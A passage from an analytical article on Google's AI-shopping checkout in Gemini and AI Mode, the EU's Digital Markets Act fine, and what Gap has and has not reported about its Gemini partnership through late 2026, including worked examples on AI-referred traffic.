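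Google may also need shopping to replace income it loses because of AI. After Alphabet's results of 28 October, Webster (2026) argued in *Google's Next Big Bet Is a Business It's Never Won* that AI was earning Google less per search, and that Google's plan to fix this depended on a business model it had never made work. Google probably earns less because people who get a full answer from AI have less reason to click on an ad. A search for "best winter running jacket" used to send many people to shops through paid links, but AI Mode can now compare the jackets itself.

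Google's total search revenue can rise even if it earns less per search. If Google earns 10 cents on each of 100 searches, it makes $10. If AI cuts that to 9 cents but leads people to make 130 searches, Google makes $11.70. Xinhua reported that Alphabet's total revenue rose in the third quarter, but that total also includes cloud computing and other businesses. Webster's argument is a strong reason for Google to want checkout to succeed, but it does not prove that checkout will make up for the lower revenue per search.

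When shoppers save items for later, Google also learns what they are considering before any retailer does, which could make its ads more valuable even if those shoppers buy elsewhere.

### Why the roadmap leaves out the European Union

In May, Google said its checkout would reach Canada and Australia within months and the United Kingdom later. It did not mention the European Union. *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026) says the omission was "not an oversight" and connects it to a fine the EU had imposed on Google in July.

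The European Commission imposed the fine under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest online platforms can favour their own services. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), €460 million was for giving Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominence in Search than competing services. The other €430 million concerned Google's app store.

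The decision does not prohibit Universal Cart. It does not cover AI Mode either, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, which examines all 153 pages of the decision. The Commission and Google are still discussing how the same principles should apply to AI Mode.

Those principles could still count against the cart. The decision treats a block of search results as a separate Google service if people can use it to compare competing offers and move towards a purchase. A block can also count as separate if Google fills it from a preselected group of suppliers instead of searching the whole web. Universal Cart combines offers from competing shops and leads to payment, and only selected merchants can use the checkout. To find a breach, the Commission would also have to identify a similar outside service, such as a price comparison site, and show that Google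 treated its own cart better. The rule protects that competing service more directly than it protects a shop like Gap.

If Google fails to comply, the Commission can impose further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. Based on the 2025 turnover of about €357 billion reported by PPC Land, the maximum is roughly €49 million a day, and the total would exceed the original €460 million within ten days. The Commission would need to take another decision before imposing these penalties.

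Google changed its European search results on 8 September to comply. Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, said the changes "degrade the user experience for Europeans" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*). Google supplied all the figures behind that claim, so outsiders cannot verify it. But the dispute gave Google a reason not to add another shopping service to the same pages while the Commission was checking its compliance.

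The dates make Constantin's explanation less certain. Google published its roadmap two months before the fine, so the fine cannot have caused Google to leave out the EU. The threat of a fine could have, because the Commission had told Google in March 2025 that it appeared to be breaking the law. The roadmap gives no reason, and Google may also have had practical ones. Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom are mainly English-speaking, while an EU launch would involve many languages and 27 sets of national tax rules. The DMA probably contributed to the decision, but the public evidence does not show how much.

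The delay is a minor problem for Gap, which makes most of its sales in North America. It matters more to Zalando, the Berlin-based fashion retailer that endorsed UCP in January and does most of its business in the EU.

### ChatGPT and Amazon in late 2026

OpenAI returned to payments with its November wallet, but it has not brought back Instant Checkout in its original form. CityNews Toronto's *Google AI lets Canadians buy from Lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart* (2026) mentions OpenAI and Meta as companies that had made checkout easier through their AI services. In ChatGPT, however, the retailer still handles much of the checkout, while Google can show its own payment screen for every participating shop.

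In April, Amazon joined the council that steers UCP, but Google has not named it among the sellers in Universal Cart. In September, a block stopped Meta's Muse AI from completing purchases on Amazon, according to Quintet. A company can help write the rules for shopping agents and still keep out those it has not approved. Amazon's council seat is not evidence that people can buy its goods inside Gemini or ChatGPT.

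Quintet suggests that Google could avoid such blocks by working directly with stores. But this gives shoppers fewer stores to choose from, because Google's checkout works only with retailers that have joined, while an agent with a wallet can try to buy from any website that lets it in.

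## May to December 2026: what Gap has reported since

By 5 December 2026, more than eight months after announcing the deal, Gap had not published an opening date for its checkout in Gemini and AI Mode. Google's published lists of participating sellers did not include Gap either, though the American lists gave only examples. The checkout may be running, but the public evidence does not confirm it for any of Gap's four brands. Gap has instead published figures on people who click through from an AI assistant to its own sites, not on the checkout inside the assistant that it promised in March.

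### Whether the checkout has opened

At least one other large fashion company appears to have begun selling in Gemini since March. In September, *Tapestry to sell via Google's Gemini app, AI Mode* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reported that items from Tapestry's Coach and Kate Spade brands were "now available for purchase" in Google's AI shopping services. That report is not conclusive, because two outlets wrote much the same about Gap in March, when Gap's technology chief was saying that the checkout had not launched. But it is easier to believe than the March reports, because by September Google had been running the checkout for other sellers for seven months.

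Shoppers may also have seen Gap in AI Mode through Direct Offers, an advertising pilot that Google started in January. PPC Land names Gap, with Chewy and L'Oréal, among the pilot's first brands. A Gap discount in AI Mode could therefore be an advertisement that leads to Gap's site, and would not show that people can pay within AI Mode.

A "Buy" button on a Gap hoodie in Gemini would be better evidence, but another shop could be reselling the hoodie, so only an order confirmation from Gap would prove that Gap itself sold it there.

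### What a loyalty member would give up

Gerjets said in March that loyalty features could come to the checkout later. Google now tells shoppers they can link their memberships with participating merchants, which apply points, rewards and member prices in Gemini. It does not name those merchants. If Gap's checkout still lacks these features, the cause is now more likely to be unfinished work at Gap or the terms of the companies' deal than a missing feature at Google.

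It is also unclear whether purchases in Gemini earn points in Encore, Gap's loyalty programme. Gap Inc.'s *Encore Membership Program FAQ* excludes purchases made through "third-party platforms (such as Instagram, eBay, or Shopify)" and does not mention Gemini. Gemini shoppers pay on Google's screen, which suggests that the exclusion applies, but Gap remains the legal seller, which suggests that it might not.

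The points are worth little to most members, who earn 5 per dollar spent. Since 500 points are worth $1, a $60 hoodie earns them 60 cents. Holders of the Encore credit card earn 25 points per dollar when they use it at Gap's brands, or $3 on the same hoodie.

Delivery could cost Encore cardholders more if they pay through a digital wallet. Members who sign in get free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and cardholders get it from $35 if they pay with the Encore card. Gap's April FAQ had no exception to the $35 threshold, but by August Gap had added one for customers who use the card through Google Pay, Apple Pay or another digital wallet.

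Gap's checkout in Gemini was to accept only Google Pay at first. Under the August rule, a cardholder buying $45 jeans would get free shipping when paying with the card directly on oldnavy.com, but not when paying in Gemini, even with a linked account. The exception covers several wallets and isn't specific to Gemini, so it isn't evidence that the checkout has opened.

### What Gap told investors

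Chief executive Richard Dickson mentioned the Google deal once in his prepared remarks on 28 May. He said Gap's most important use of AI was helping its teams decide what to design, buy and restock. For customers, he spoke of "extending discovery through new AI-powered shopping partnerships", including the one with Gemini. Gap's published text of the remarks has no launch date for the checkout and does not describe paying in the chat.

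That was a change of emphasis from March, when in-chat checkout was the main news. Discovery means helping people find products, which an assistant can do by linking to Gap's site. But one phrase in a long speech is weak evidence that Gap had changed its plans.

Gap also did not present the partnership as a source of growth. On the same call, chief financial officer Katrina O'Connell lowered the forecast for the year's sales growth to between 1% and 2%. She was counting on denim, activewear, and newer lines such as beauty products and licensed sports clothing for the second half.

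Dickson had promised more detail on technology "in the coming quarters". But neither executive mentioned Gemini, Google or AI shopping in the prepared remarks that Gap Inc. (2026) published for its call on 27 August.

Old Navy's comparable sales fell 4% in the quarter. Dickson attributed about three percentage points of the fall to women's summer clothes, and said that marketing had also brought in fewer shoppers than expected. His remedies included a denim campaign with the musician Cardi B and a video series with the YouTube creator MrBeast. This would have been a natural place to mention Gemini if it had already been bringing Old Navy large numbers of customers, though a small but promising channel could easily have gone unmentioned.

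Gap published its third-quarter results on 19 November and lowered its outlook again. Broderick (2026), in *Gap lowers outlook as warmer weather weighs on clothing demand*, linked the weak demand to the weather. Executives may have discussed Gemini on the earnings call, or when they answered analysts' questions earlier in the year. If they gave an opening date, Gap did not repeat it in its AI shopping announcement two weeks after the results.

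The Gap brand's recovery began more than two years before the Google announcement, so the deal can't have caused it. Howland (2026) reported in *Warm weather thwarts Old Navy recovery, as Gap continues to shine* that the brand's comparable sales had grown for 12 quarters in a row. Growth rose from 6% in the last financial year to 10% in the quarter from February to April 2026, but even if the checkout had opened on the day of the announcement, it would have been available for less than half of that quarter.

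### The tools Gap launched in October

On 5 October, at the start of San Francisco Tech Week, Gerjets presented new AI shopping tools. Old Navy and Banana Republic added conversational search, which lets customers describe what they want in ordinary language instead of choosing keywords and filters. The Gap brand joined Alta Daily, a styling app where people put together outfits and try them on an avatar. Shoppers can also find Gap Inc.'s clothes on Daydream, an AI fashion search service.

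| Tool | Brands | Where it runs | Where the shopper pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational search | Old Navy, Banana Republic | The brands' own sites and apps | The brands' own sites and apps |
| Alta Daily | Gap | Alta's app | Gap did not specify |
| Daydream | Gap Inc. products; Gap did not specify brands | Daydream's platform | Gap did not specify |

Howland (2026) reported in *Gap unveils AI-assisted shopping, three decades after its first website* that the tools were for all of the company's brands. But Gap Inc.'s *30 Years After Putting Fashion Online* mentions the tools only in connection with Old Navy, Gap and Banana Republic. Athleta, whose sales are falling fastest, did not get a tool of its own.

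Gap presented the two conversational search tools, Alta Daily and Daydream, as ways to discover clothes and did not promise checkout inside either, so purchases stay with Gap.

Conversational search lets Gap record what customers ask for and which suggestions they reject, and customers can sign in and use their points as usual. But it reaches only people who are already on one of Gap's own sites or apps.

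In October, Gerjets said Gap expected that "over time" AI would go beyond recommendations and help act on customers' behalf. The company wrote that it "continues to explore agentic commerce" and did not mention Gemini. If its checkout in Gemini had been open for months by then, Gap would have had an obvious example to give. The omission makes it somewhat less likely that the checkout was open and doing well, but a company launching new products has other reasons not to mention an old one.

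Gap's other AI projects in 2026 also mostly concerned channels it controls. *Gap Inc. plots AI-led marketing modernization effort* (Kelly, 2026) reported in June that the company was working with Google Cloud, the marketing technology company Zeta Global and the consultancy Publicis Sapient on its own marketing channels. In November, Gap Inc. described how it uses Devin, an AI software engineer made by Cognition, to look for faults on its shopping sites and write fixes that its engineers then review. Gap estimates that Devin has recovered "millions in sales" that it might otherwise have lost to system failures. It did not explain the estimate, and it has not given even a rough figure of this kind for Gemini.

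### The Black Friday weekend

On 4 December, Gap Inc. reported that AI-referred visits to its American sites from Thursday 26 to Monday 30 November had risen nearly eightfold in a year. These visitors bought more often than other visitors, made larger purchases on average and brought in around 13% more revenue per visit.

None of these results include purchases completed inside Gemini, so they don't show how many orders Gemini shoppers placed that weekend. If the in-chat checkout was popular, it could even have reduced the growth in AI-referred traffic, because some people who used it would otherwise have clicked through to Gap's site.

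Gap did not publish the number of AI-referred visits but called them a "small portion" of its online traffic. As an invented example, suppose these visits rose from 0.25% of traffic to 2% while total traffic stayed the same. Out of a million visits, 20,000 would then come from AI platforms. If an ordinary visit brings in $5.00, an AI-referred visit brings in 13% more, or $5.65.

AI-referred revenue = 20,000 × $5.65 = $113,000

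Other revenue = 980,000 × $5.00 = $4,900,000

AI-referred share = $113,000 ÷ $5,013,000 ≈ 2.25%

Had the AI-referred visitors spent no more than anyone else, they would have brought in $100,000. The 13% advantage is therefore worth $13,000 in this example, or about a quarter of 1% of online revenue. Nearly all of the $113,000 comes from the number of visits, which Gap has not disclosed. Other starting points fit its description equally well:

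| AI-referred share of visits, 2025 | Share of visits, 2026 | Share of online revenue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.45% |
| 0.25% | 2% | 2.25% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 4.5% |

Gap said in its November announcement that it had recorded more than 75 million online sessions and over 5 million orders during nine days of holiday shopping in 2025. That is about one order for every 15 sessions. If AI platforms supplied 2% of that many sessions, they would account for 1.5 million visits and, at the average rate, about 100,000 orders. This is only a rough guide to the 2026 weekend, because that weekend was four days shorter and Gap did not limit the 2025 totals to its American sites.

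A 2.25% share of a full year's online sales would be about $135 million, less than 1% of Gap's total sales. Some of those customers would have bought from Gap anyway, so Gap would gain less than that.

The 13% advantage in revenue per visit is modest, and it also limits how much these shoppers can differ from others in conversion rate and order size. Gap reported that both were higher, and multiplying them gives revenue per visit, so neither can be more than about 13% higher. For instance, if AI-referred visitors converted at a rate 5% above everyone else's, their orders would be about 8% larger.

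The eightfold growth is harder to interpret, partly because a large multiple is easier to reach from a low starting point. More people were using AI assistants than a year earlier, but the Gemini app's audience grew by only about 50%. If other assistants grew at a similar pace, larger audiences can explain only part of the rise. The assistants may also have shown more links to shops in general, or more links to Gap because its product data had improved. Gap did not say which platforms it counted or whether it included clicks on its own ads in AI Mode.

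### Whether these shoppers were already closer to buying

Gerjets called the quality of the AI-driven visits "compelling". But the assistants may simply have been sending people to Gap who had already made up their minds. Someone who asks for black jeans under $50, compares four pairs in the chat and then taps the link to Old Navy has done much of their choosing before they reach the site. Gap's other visitors include people who opened a marketing email out of curiosity or came back to check on a delivery.

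A small difference in the mix of visitors would be enough to produce Gap's result. Suppose that, however they arrive, visitors who are ready to buy bring in an average of $12.50 per visit and those who are browsing bring in $4.00.

| | Ready to buy | Browsing | Revenue per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other visitors | 30% | 70% | $6.55 |
| AI-referred visitors | 40% | 60% | $7.40 |

The AI-referred visitors bring in 13% more per visit here, even though the assistant has not persuaded anyone to spend more. It might still have helped Gap by sending people who were ready to buy and would otherwise have gone to a competitor. Gap's figures do not distinguish these buyers from regular customers who already had Gap in mind and used an assistant to get there faster.

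The mix of brands could have the same effect. Gap combined the results from all its American sites, and a sweater from Banana Republic usually costs more than one from Old Navy. If assistants sent proportionally more people to Banana Republic, revenue per visit would be higher for AI-referred traffic even if those people behaved like other visitors to each site. Results for each brand would show whether this had happened.

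Gap's count may also understate the influence of AI. A person might choose a hoodie in ChatGPT and later type gap.com into a browser. Gap would probably record that visit as direct traffic, and the sale would count towards the group it compares with AI-referred visitors.

Gap could learn more from an experiment. It could pick half its products at random, send AI platforms fuller descriptions of only those items, and compare the two halves' total sales across all channels. This would count purchases by people who came back later by another route, and the result would not depend on who chose to click. It would still overstate the benefit if shoppers merely switched from one Gap hoodie to another.

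Gap did not compare its results with those of other retailers, so its figures do not show whether it gained more from AI assistants than its competitors did. A fair comparison would need data that cover the same five days and country and use the same definition of an AI platform. One company might count only clicks from chatbots such as ChatGPT, while another also includes AI Mode. Surveys of shoppers' plans, such as the Canadian poll that Google cited in November, do not measure what shoppers actually did.

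Walmart's ChatGPT result is not a benchmark either, because Walmart compared two ways of paying for products found in the chat, while Gap compared visitors who clicked through from AI platforms with its other visitors.
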